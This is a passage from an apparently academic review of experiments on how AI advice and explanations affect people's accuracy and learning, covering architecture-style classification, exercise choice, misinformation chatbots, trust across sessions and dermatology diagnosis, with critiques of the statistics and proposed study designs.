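The traveller could in principle discover this difference from experience, but not in one evening. Twenty reviews would include about six short ones. Even if the traveller learned the truth about each, an accuracy estimate based on six cases would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points, as large as the gap between the tool's accuracy of 45 percent and the traveller's own 65 percent. With 300 short reviews, the standard error would fall to about 3 points.

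## What people keep from wrong explanations after the AI is gone

Someone who reads an AI's explanations for many cases may learn about the task as well as about the AI. But an AI can give a right answer with a wrong reason. Language models are prone to this because the reasons they write don't necessarily reflect how they arrived at the answer. A person who accepts such an answer decides correctly, but may apply the false reason to later decisions.

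*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) looked for this carry-over in 160 people recruited online in the United States. Participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, styles that most people find hard to tell apart.

Everyone first read a short description of each style and classified six buildings alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups of 40, and each person classified twelve more buildings. One group had no help, and another saw the style chosen by the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The other two groups saw this advice with an explanation of up to three sentences, which was always correct in one group and always wrong in the other. The researchers made sure that the advice itself was always right. Finally, all participants classified six new buildings alone and described each style in their own words. The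 experiment did not test the effect of repetition, since everyone in the explanation groups saw twelve explanations.

To produce the wrong explanations, the researchers asked GPT-4o to mislead the reader by naming real elements of the photograph that did not fit its answer. They avoided reasons that people could disprove just by looking at the photograph.

### One Georgian building

GPT-4o correctly identified a Georgian building in one of the photographs, but the wrong explanation gave vertical lines and geometric forms as the reason. According to the descriptions participants had read, upward-pointing vertical lines are typical of Art Deco. Georgian buildings have symmetrical fronts, brick or stone walls, and fan-shaped windows above the doors.

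A participant who follows the advice answers "Georgian" and earns the four-pence bonus. If they also remember the explanation's false claim that vertical lines are a sign of Georgian architecture, they might wrongly answer "Georgian" in the final test when they see an Art Deco tower with strong vertical lines. Without the explanation, they might have noticed the Georgian building's symmetry and brick instead.

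### Accuracy with the AI and afterwards

Spitzer and colleagues measured people's procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to do the task, by their accuracy on the buildings they judged without AI help. Guessing would give 33 percent accuracy.

| Group | Alone, before | Main task | Alone, afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 |
| Advice only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.7 |
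| Advice with correct explanations | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 |

During the main task, people given wrong explanations were significantly less accurate than people given correct ones (p = 0.021). The advice was always right, so every error in these groups was underreliance. Some participants may have noticed that the reasons did not match the style descriptions, which they could reopen during this phase.

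Afterwards, people who had seen wrong explanations scored 9 points lower than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085 after correction for multiple comparisons). The reported test implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 20 points lower to about 1 point higher. In the preprint, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) counted the same result as support for their hypothesis, citing the uncorrected p-value of 0.043. The journal version concludes that the data do not support the hypothesis, although its abstract still reports impaired procedural knowledge.

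The case is weakened further because the group with correct explanations was already 6.7 points ahead of the group with wrong ones before the main task, so most of the later gap could come from who happened to be in each group. The two groups' improvements differed by only 2.5 points (p = 0.97). Even people with wrong explanations improved by 11 points, presumably because they learned from twelve correctly labelled photographs. GPT-4o wrote the false reasons for one photograph at a time, so they may also have been too inconsistent for people to learn a rule from them.

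Spitzer and colleagues also point out that once the AI was gone, accuracy fell most in the group with wrong explanations, by 22.7 points. It fell by 22.5 points with advice only, 20.0 with correct explanations and 9.6 in the group that never had the AI. The researchers interpret the larger falls as poor retention of knowledge. But someone who copied perfect advice without learning anything would also show a large fall, and the fall with wrong explanations was almost the same as with advice alone.

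The best evidence of harm comes from participants' written descriptions of the styles. A language model scored these against the study's descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6 percent on average, significantly lower than the average of 62.4 percent for people who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046). The scores after wrong explanations did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen correct explanations (60.0 percent) or had no AI (57.2 percent). The scores may partly reflect memory for the study's descriptions, because participants had read them at the start and one high-scoring answer repeats much of the wording.

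The experiment therefore gives some evidence that wrong explanations made people worse at describing what distinguishes the styles, but does not establish that they made people worse at recognising the styles.

### Why RAIR and RSR miss the harm

RAIR does not depend on why people switch to the AI's right answer. A participant who first thought the building was Art Deco and then accepted "Georgian" because of its vertical lines would count as a success. RSR can't be calculated in this experiment because the AI was never wrong.

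A false rule can even raise RAIR. Suppose Anna and Ben each classify twelve buildings in a two-stage design with an AI that is always right. (Spitzer and colleagues did not record first answers in this way.) Only Ben has learned a false rule.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Switches to the AI's right answer | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 |
| RAIR | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| RSR | undefined | undefined |
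| Final accuracy | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Ben knows less than Anna, but the AI corrects more of his mistakes, so he has a higher RAIR and the same final score. The difference in their knowledge shows only in their first answers or in a later test without the AI.

Even if the AI sometimes made mistakes, RSR might not reflect the harm. The calculation would leave out the buildings that Ben now gets wrong at first, so his RSR might not change even though he would be less able to catch the AI's errors.

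Trust ratings would not help detect wrong explanations either, because average trust was slightly higher with them (47.1 percent of the maximum) than with advice alone (44.7 percent), and about the same as with correct explanations (48.8 percent).

### Explanations that address a likely mistake

Explanations can also improve people's later decisions without the AI. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2024) compared two ways of explaining the same advice. One-sided explanations give the reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive explanations show why that choice is better than a particular alternative, ideally the one the person had in mind.

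Participants chose the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The AI suggested pilates. The one-sided explanation was that pilates is gentle enough for her, builds strength and flexibility, and often takes place indoors in groups. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

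The one-sided version is reasonable, but it would not help someone who thinks resistance training also meets most of Natalie's needs. The contrastive version focuses on the point that person has overlooked.

To find that point, the researchers used two scoring models. One, based on a kinesiology expert's rankings, gave each exercise marks for how well its intensity, benefits and setting suited the person, and weighted the marks by importance. The other used weights learned from lay people's choices to predict the most likely wrong answer. For each feature, the system then calculated

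contrast = expert's weight × (mark for the AI's choice − mark for the likely wrong answer)

A positive result became an argument for the AI's choice, and a negative one a concession. The explanation left out any feature on which the two exercises did equally well. GPT-4 then turned the arguments and concessions into sentences.

The analysis covers 628 people recruited online. They answered five questions alone, then fourteen with or without the AI, then five more alone. The simulated AI gave the best answer to ten of the fourteen. In two further groups, the contrastive explanations used a different alternative, either a random exercise or the participant's own first answer.

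| Group | Accepted wrong advice | Right answers alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely wrong answer | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random answer | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 59% | 43% |

The last column is adjusted for accuracy on the first five questions. Explanations that contrasted the answer with a likely wrong one led to significantly better unaided decisions than one-sided explanations did (p = 0.02). The gain was a modest 8 percentage points, less than half a question out of five. One-sided explanations did not significantly improve unaided accuracy compared with no AI.

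Contrastive explanations did not make people better at using the advice. Accuracy with the AI did not differ significantly between explanations that used the likely wrong answer as the contrast (56 percent) and one-sided explanations (58 percent). When the AI was wrong, participants with any kind of AI support chose the best exercise only 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people without the AI on the same questions. If the contrastive group also scored 14 percent when the AI was wrong, its overall score implies about 73 percent on the ten questions with good advice.

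Overreliance may have stayed high because of how the researchers simulated errors. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that lay people were most likely to choose by mistake, and the explanation compared it with an even less suitable one. People who weighed the two options would still reach a wrong answer.

### How much the contrast contributed

The evidence that the alternative has to match the person's thinking is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Participants learned more when the alternative was the likely wrong answer than when it was random, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). A random exercise from the list may still have been a useful comparison because it usually met at least some of the character's needs. The person's own answer should have been the most relevant contrast, but using it did not work significantly better than one-sided explanations.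 In that group, participants who had already chosen the AI's answer saw a one-sided explanation, so the group saw fewer contrasts.

Participants may also have learned to be wary of the popular exercises, which is simpler than learning to match exercises to people. The alternative labelled as many people's choice was always wrong, and the same seven exercises appeared in every question.

Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20 percent or kept choosing the same exercise, but only in the AI groups. This could exaggerate the benefit of having the AI compared with no AI, though it should affect the comparison between explanation formats less.

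Participants' sense of competence did not correlate with their actual improvement. This matters for studies that measure only what people say about explanations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), for instance, reports that contrastive explanations of a software agent's behaviour increased trust and self-rated understanding, but it did not test whether people acquired a skill. Like the exercise experiment, it compared explanations but did not test repetition.

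### Help that left no lasting improvement

In a larger experiment, people did better while using the AI, but afterwards they did no better than before. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, recruited 1,200 people to identify three similar species of wild bee. Participants classified ten photographs alone, ten with help from the image-recognition network ResNet50, and ten more alone.

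Two of the six groups saw the network's answer, alone or with its confidence. Two others also saw small image patches representing visual concepts, marked green if they had counted towards the answer and red if they had not. The last two saw the three most similar photographs from the network's training data.

Accuracy rose in all six groups while they had the AI, and returned to about its starting level when they worked alone again. Explanations made no noticeable difference to either result, but they did affect how often participants agreed with the AI's wrong answers. Participants agreed with 63 and 69 percent of them when they saw similar photographs, 45 and 48 percent when they saw coloured patches, and 47 percent when they saw only the answer.

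The similar photographs may have been persuasive because they made a wrong answer look plausible. Participants would have had to work out for themselves which features the bees shared in order to learn from them. The explanations in the exercise experiment stated such a feature in words. This difference could explain why evidence of learning appeared only in the exercise experiment, but the two experiments also differed in subject, pay and number of questions.

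Chiaburu and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI throughout. They acknowledge that fatigue could therefore have hidden some learning. Their experiment tested explanation formats but not repetition.

Two recent studies of AI help in general also found conflicting immediate after-effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had practised fraction problems with an AI then solved fewer problems without it, and skipped more, than people who had practised alone. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the researchers excluded people who failed most of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass by submitting the AI's answers. They designed the paper's second experiment to remove this problem.

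By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm when participants did a follow-up immediately after the AI-assisted task. People with less education did modestly better if they had used the AI, and the smaller gain among more educated people was not significant. The paper calls this carry-over rather than learning, because the follow-up did not require participants to apply the same skills to a new task. Neither study compared explanation formats or amounts of exposure.

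### Features that could help or harm

The architecture experiment compared explanations that were always right with explanations that were always wrong, but real systems produce a mixture. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested explanations that were correct 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the time. Participants used them to predict an AI's decisions and received feedback after each of 20 training cases. Only the group with fully correct explanations did better than chance during training, starting at about the seventh case. The experiment measured what people learned about the AI rather than about the task, but if the same holds for learning a task, a few wrong explanations could prevent people from learning a true rule even if they don't teach a false one.

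A false rule should be easier to learn when the explanations repeat it, and a system with a systematic fault could give the same wrong reason hundreds of times. None of these experiments compared repeated errors with errors that varied.

How much thinking is left to the person may also matter. In three experiments reported in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina gave people simulated AI advice about nutrition. People learned nothing when they saw a recommendation with an explanation, even if they had made their own choice first. They learned when they saw only the explanation and had to decide for themselves. But the exercise experiment shows that people can learn from an explanation that comes with a recommendation, at least when the explanation addresses a likely mistake.

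Bianchi, Zou and Zhou (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found signs of a similar pattern in chat logs from two groups (139 and 111 people) who solved game-like problems with an AI. Participants did better alone afterwards when the AI had explained the current state of the problem, and worse when it had told them the next move. These are correlations, so the difference may arise because weaker players asked for the next move more often.

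The features that help people learn from correct explanations could make wrong ones more harmful. When an explanation comes without a recommendation, people have to use its reasons to reach an answer, so a false reason would lead them directly to a wrong one. A wrong contrastive explanation could lead people to abandon a correct belief. No study has directly tested either possibility. Buçinca and colleagues included four wrong recommendations in the exercise experiment, each with an argument for a common mistake, but their results combine learning from these with learning from the ten good ones. Asking participants separate questions at the end about the points the AI got wrong would show whether they had learned its mistakes, and repeating those questions weeks later would show whether they had retained them.

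## Month-long conversations about news and effects between sessions

The architecture and exercise experiments tested people soon after they had used the AI and did not measure what they still knew weeks later. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, brought 67 people back twice over a month. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The study combined multi-turn explanations with repeated sessions, but everyone had the same kind of conversation on the same schedule, so there were no comparison groups for testing the effect of either.

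Each news item was a headline with a photograph. Some were genuine, and others were AI-generated. The sessions took place in weeks 0, 2 and 4 and lasted about 40 minutes.

| Stage | Task | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | judge alone and rate confidence from 0 to 100 | 2 real, 2 fake |
| With AI | discuss each item for up to nine exchanges, then judge it again | the same 4 |
| After AI | judge alone | 4 new ones, plus 2 from the previous session in weeks 2 and 4 |

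The chatbot was instructed to persuade the participant of the truth. It searched Google for the headline and inspected the image. One participant thought a real photograph of voters in a village in Kyrgyzstan was fake because the soldiers in it looked staged. The chatbot answered that the New York Times had reported the vote and that soldiers often guard polling stations in unstable countries. The participant ended up 100 percent confident that the item was real.

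Another participant correctly thought an item about the World Economic Forum was fake, and asked who ran the organisation and what it had achieved. The chatbot answered without mentioning the photograph. The participant's confidence rose from 60 to 75 percent, but nothing in the conversation would have helped them recognise another fake.

### Accuracy with and without the chatbot

Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points during the conversations (22.4 in week 0, 15.3 in week 2 and 26.1 in week 4). Participants corrected 81 percent of their wrong first answers and kept 98.7 percent of their right ones. These figures imply that they got roughly 73 percent of the items right before the conversation and 94 percent after it. Because the chatbot's verdicts were right, RSR is undefined and the 81 percent is a RAIR of 0.81, well above the 0.60 of the best group in the loan experiment.

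When participants judged new items alone after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The week 0 figure comes from the end of the first session, when participants had already used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the drop as a fall from the level before the study started.

| New items judged alone | Change per two weeks | Change over four weeks | p |
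|---|---|---|---|
| All | −7.7 points | −15 points | < 0.001 |
| Fake | −12.9 points | −26 points | < 0.001 |
| Real | −1.5 points | −3 points | 0.62 |

The four-week fall has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 24 points, based on the standard error of the overall trend. The paper also reports a direct comparison of week 4 with week 0, but that comparison's test statistic (12.40) is the square of the trend's (3.52), so it is the same test and adds no evidence.

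By week 4, participants accepted many more fakes as real. If they had simply become more inclined to answer "real", their accuracy on real items should also have risen, unless it was already near its maximum.

### Other explanations for the decline

Rani and colleagues conclude that using the AI eroded people's ability to detect fakes. The best measure of a lasting loss is how well people judged items at the start of each session, two weeks after they had last used the chatbot. This accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy on new items fell by 8.5 points more, but if the two estimates are about equally precise, that difference has a standard error of about 6 and could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it probably arose because participants judged the new items at the end of the session, and they may have made less effort with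 them on their third visit than on their first.

Rani and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their study had no group that made the same judgements without the chatbot. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *Althea* and found that accuracy can fall without any AI. They randomly assigned 640 people to read unrelated news, read an AI's written verdict on a claim with its evidence, or explore the evidence in a guided conversation. The AI ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. About ten days later, participants judged five of the same claims and five new ones without the AI.

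| Group | Same claims, straight after | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 58.2% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Written verdict | 85.2% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided conversation | 84.1% | 58.3% | 58.7% |

People who never used the AI did 9 points worse on the repeated claims (p = 0.006), possibly because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Without this group, the researchers might have blamed such a drop on the AI.

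On new claims, neither AI group differed significantly from the group without AI. The test statistics are consistent with a guided conversation changing accuracy by anywhere from about −10 to +5 points, so a single session is unlikely to have lowered it by 15 points. The experiment compared explanation formats but did not test repetition.

An earlier one-session study by the MIT team, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), also found neither learning nor harm. In it, 80 people discussed four news items with GPT-4o for three exchanges each. Their accuracy rose from about 60 to 90 percent on those items but was about 60 percent on four new ones (p = 0.88).

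### Item difficulty, sample size and dropout

The new items in week 4 may also have been harder. The researchers divided 49 items among the three weeks, and their statistical model adjusts for differences between people but not between items. If each week had its own set, each set contained only about eight fakes. If accuracy varies between fakes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difficulty of two such sets would typically differ by about 10 points by chance. Adding this uncertainty would widen the confidence interval for the fall in accuracy on fakes from 15–37 points to roughly 3–48. A decline would still be likely, but its size would be very uncertain.

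Each participant judged only four new items per session. On such a test, the score of someone who is right 70 percent of the time would have a standard error of 23 percentage points, so the study provides little evidence about which participants declined. The paper also reports 1,512 judgements per stage, but 67 people judging four new items in each of three sessions would make only 804. The figures reported with the main test imply about 660 judgements, perhaps because the researchers excluded items that participants had seen before.

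Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. The analysis follows the same 67 people throughout, so the decline cannot be due to changes in who took the tests. But people who stay for three sessions may respond to a chatbot differently from those who leave.

### Conversation features linked to later accuracy

Rani and colleagues had a language model label the conversations for 21 tactics. They calculated how each tactic correlated with accuracy on fake items, both during the conversation and on new items afterwards.

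| What the chatbot did | Share of conversations | Correlation during | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | 83% | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| Probed further over several messages | 92% | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Asked about flaws in the image | 23% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Asked what the person already knew | 69% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Asked how confident the person was | 44% | −0.11 | −0.42 |
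| Played devil's advocate | 13% | −0.56 | −0.24 |

People did slightly worse during conversations with more questions but better on their own afterwards. MIT News quotes Danry as recommending AIs that "ask" over those that "tell". These correlations are the study's main support for that recommendation.

The evidence is weak. The counts behind the percentages show that the percentages cover only 48 cases, although participants had about 800 conversations. The correlation for guiding questions was barely significant (p = 0.047) and would not remain so after correction for the eleven or more tactics tested. The correlation for confidence questions would remain significant (p = 0.003), but it is unclear what that label measures. All three full conversations printed in the paper begin with the chatbot asking for a confidence rating, yet the label applies to fewer than half of the cases. The chatbot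 also responded to what people wrote, so good reasoning may have led it to ask more questions.

The conversations also changed over the month. The share of participants' messages containing words of agreement rose from 20.9 to 28.5 percent, which the paper treats as a possible sign of overreliance. But the chatbot was always right, so agreeing with it more often is reasonable, and the list of agreement words includes "okay" and "yes". The share of chatbot messages that questioned the participant fell from 36 percent in week 0 to about 25 percent in week 2. If the chatbot's questions help people learn, this change alone could have made the later sessions less useful.

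Participants' written comments don't provide firmer evidence of dependence. The researchers sorted people into five groups by how their comments changed, and labelled 14 of the 67 "dependency developers". But the paper quotes the same participant's comment about being "fairly passive" as an example of both this group and the "growing skeptics", so the boundaries between the groups are unclear.

### Wrong advice after a good record

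Before the study, GPT-4o misclassified 6 of 55 candidate items, and the researchers removed them. This avoided misleading participants, but it also eliminated the cases that would have shown whether people reject wrong advice. At that 11 percent error rate, the chatbot would have been wrong in about 88 conversations, or one or two per participant. Participants may have become dependent on the chatbot, or they may have learned that it was reliable while remaining able to catch an error.

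*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this within a single session. Participants answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much the participant relied on the model after that.

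When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, while one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, the accurate model persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 48 percent, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. Participants could not tell from the conversations alone that a model had been wrong every time.

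A model with a good record also misled students more when it later made an error. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, 24 students had four conversations with a model that was always right and then one in which it argued for a false answer. Their confidence moved about 46 points towards that answer. The shift was about 23 points for 21 students whose model had been right half the time. The researchers tested this difference only for true and false answers combined, where it was 14 points (p = 0.026).

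Another of their experiments varied both the model's record of accuracy and whether it held a conversation or only stated an answer. Conversations persuaded people much more than stated answers, but the effect of a good record on persuasion did not differ significantly between the two formats. None of the experiments varied the number of conversations, so they tested the effect of the AI's past accuracy but not the effect of repetition.

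### First impressions across sessions

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues at Delft and Zurich changed an AI's accuracy between sessions in *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (2021). They had 201 people search for housing in three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two tasks, and in each task participants earned 25 pence for finding the one home out of twelve that met a set of three or five requirements. They could search by hand or ask a simulated AI for a suggestion, which they could check by opening the home's details.

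In each session, the AI was either always right or always wrong, and eight groups covered every possible order of right and wrong sessions. The experiment tested repeated sessions with changing accuracy, but the AI gave no explanations.

Trust developed slowly. When the AI's accuracy stayed the same from one session to the next, trust usually moved in the expected direction, but often by too little to be significant. Trust fell significantly when a bad session followed a good one. When two good sessions followed a bad one, it rose after each good session.

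People whose only good session was the first reported more trust on average than people whose only good session was the last (p = 0.013). Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence that first impressions matter across sessions. However, averaging over all three sessions favours an early success even if first impressions have no special weight. For example, if trust starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards 1 after a good session and halfway towards 0 after a bad one, the average of the three post-session values is 0.44 when the good session comes first and 0.31 when it comes last.

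| Only good session | Trust after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Last | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

This rule gives the first session no special weight, but average trust is still higher when the good session comes first, because an early success also raises trust in the later sessions.

Participants' behavior in the third session is more informative. The next table shows how often those who asked for a suggestion submitted it, averaged over the two tasks.

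| Sessions 1 and 2 | Submitted when the AI was right in session 3 | Submitted when it was wrong in session 3 |
|---|---|---|
| right, right | 87% | 11% |
| right, wrong | 82% | 14% |
| wrong, right | 63% | 6% |
| wrong, wrong | 70% | 14% |

People whose first session had gone well accepted correct suggestions more often than the others, but accepted wrong ones about as often. A good first session seems to have reduced underreliance without increasing overreliance. This pattern is tentative, because each figure comes from 7 to 19 people per task, and participants who distrusted the AI may have stopped asking for suggestions.

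Jones and colleagues' students were more easily misled after the AI had built up a good record, probably because its advice was harder to check. A home seeker can quickly compare a suggestion with the list of requirements, whereas a student must solve the physics problem to know whether the AI's argument is sound. Checking was also hard in the news study, since participants could not look anything up or read the chatbot's sources.

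### Isolating carry-over between sessions

Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect measures carry-over by comparing people who have used the AI with people who never have. If they judge the same items at the same times, differences in item difficulty and changes that would have happened anyway affect both groups equally. For example, if accuracy falls by 15 points among people who used the AI and by 9 among those who never did, the carry-over is −6 points.

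Changes in skill must be measured from a test that both groups take before anyone uses the AI. Churina and colleagues also calculated changes from the scores right after the task. By that measure, the group with written verdicts lost 18.8 points more on repeated claims than the group without AI, but it had started 27 points higher and was still 8 points ahead at the end. The larger drop shows that the correction faded, not that people lost skill.

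Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, recommends two comparison groups, one that practises the task without AI and one that spends the time on something unrelated. In Trattner's invented example, people later judge new claims with 70 percent accuracy after practising with AI, 70 percent after practising alone and 60 percent after no practice. Practising with AI improves their accuracy, but no more than practising alone does. A researcher who used only the no-practice group for comparison would see a 10-point benefit from practising with AI, while one who used only the group that practised alone would see no difference.

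Using new items in each session prevents people from remembering answers, but the sets must be equally hard. Researchers can test the items on other people first and then rotate the sets. A third of the participants would see sets A, B and C in that order, another third B, C and A, and the rest C, A and B. Each set then appears equally often in each session, so differences in difficulty between sets cannot be mistaken for a change over time.

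The order of tasks within a session matters too. Trattner describes an experiment in which 552 adults practised checking health claims. Those who had practised with an AI then judged four new claims with its help, followed by four without. Without the AI, accuracy fell from 88.6 to 69.2 percent in one AI group and from 92.1 to 64.3 percent in the other. But the unaided claims always came last, so fatigue or practice could have affected these gaps. Randomizing which claims come with AI help would solve this problem, but it would not remove the bias from earlier advice that Wang and Baiocchi describe. The main test of carry-over should therefore come at a later session, before anyone sees the AI again.

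Studies also need far fewer participants when each person completes more items. Suppose that people's true accuracy averages 70 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a carry-over of 5 points. They need about 390 people per group with four items each, but about 145 with sixteen. If they lost participants at the same rate as Rani and colleagues did, they would have to recruit about 230 people per group to end up with 145. They would also have to check whether one group loses more people than another.

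To find out whether repeated explanations change how people respond to errors, the final session needs an AI that is sometimes wrong.

| Group | Earlier sessions | Final session, first part | Final session, second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | accurate AI with explanations | new items alone | less accurate AI |
| Answers only | accurate AI without explanations | new items alone | less accurate AI |
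| Practice | same items without AI | new items alone | less accurate AI |
| No practice | unrelated task | new items alone | less accurate AI |

The first part of the final session measures unaided accuracy. In the second part, everyone uses the two-stage design with the same AI, so the researchers can compare RAIR and RSR between groups. If people who had used the accurate AI kept fewer of their right answers than people using an AI for the first time, the AI's good record would have made them more vulnerable to its errors. Comparing the top two groups would show whether explanations had added to that effect. Half of each group should also learn the right answer after each item, since Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to an AI's accuracy only when they got this feedback.

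## The same explanations for the public and for physicians in skin diagnosis

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people or students, who had little knowledge to check an explanation against, whereas physicians have more. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison between the two kinds of user in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, giving the same four formats of AI support to 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

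### Two tasks and four formats

Lay participants decided whether each photograph of skin showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. They first learned the "ABCDE" rule, a list of warning signs such as asymmetry, an irregular border and mixed colours. Each person judged 12 photographs, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on ten.

Physicians and students had a much harder task. They also saw 12 photographs, but they had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each, with the most likely one first. Ten showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a skin lymphoma, and two showed other conditions. The AI was right on an average of about 9.5 of the 12. In earlier tests its accuracy had averaged only 48 percent across the main diseases, so the choice of photographs made it look much more accurate than it was.

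Image-recognition networks that the researchers had trained made the predictions. Participants saw them in one of four formats.

| Format | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | the AI's diagnosis and its confidence |
| Heat map | the image regions that most affected the diagnosis |
| Similar images | three training photographs with the same diagnosis |
| Written explanation | bullet points naming visible features that support the diagnosis |

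GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can read images, wrote the explanations in 2024. The researchers gave it the photograph and the network's diagnosis and asked for the reasons. It therefore gave reasons for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones, and those reasons did not describe how the network had reached its answer. The prompt also told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made the explanations sound more confident.

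The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of two orders. In the human-first order, which is the two-stage design, people first decided alone, then decided again with the AI's advice. In the AI-first order, people saw the advice together with the photograph and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. The experiment tested explanation formats and order, but not repetition.

### Lay participants

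With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. On melanomas, accuracy rose by half a point, which is well within chance.

The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each format.

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
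| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues similarly found that Theta's explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

The evidence that written explanations differ from the prediction alone is moderate. In the main model, neither the larger gain when the AI was right (p = 0.18) nor the larger loss when it was wrong (p = 0.11) was significant by itself. The combined difference was significant, with the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice about 11 points wider with written explanations (p = 0.032). The text of the preprint instead gives 4.8 points (p = 0.035) for this comparison, but that is the difference between the two gains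 when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6), so it probably belongs to another test. The researchers did not correct for comparing several formats.

A written explanation can mislead a careful reader, as one of the AI's errors shows. The network diagnosed melanoma in a photograph of a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks unusual but is not cancer. One reason GPT-4V gave was "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A participant who checked this against the photograph could have seen some asymmetry, which the tutorial had just named as a warning sign, so checking the explanation would have made the wrong diagnosis more convincing. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely described features that were absent and more often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to make out.

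In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a line that crossed a wall proved the AI wrong. In skin diagnosis, an explanation could correctly describe a mole in the photograph as asymmetric without settling the diagnosis, because some harmless moles are asymmetric too. To reject the explanation, a reader needed to know how much weight to give asymmetry, which a short tutorial could hardly teach.

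Lay people also paid little attention to how good the written reasons were. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and usefulness, with only fair to moderate agreement. When the AI was right but the dermatologists rated its explanation as poor, people gained about 11 points more from written explanations than from heat maps, and about 9 points more than from similar images.

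### The break-even point for written explanations

Written explanations gave lay people the best average because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. With a less accurate AI, the larger losses would eventually outweigh the larger gains. Let p be the share of photographs on which the AI is right. The average change in accuracy is then

written explanation: 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

prediction only: 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

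Written explanations give the better average when

4.8p > 6.5(1 − p), or p > 6.5 ÷ 11.3 = 0.58

| AI accuracy | Written explanation | Prediction only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| 58% | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 70% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 83% | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 95% | +11.7 | +7.4 |

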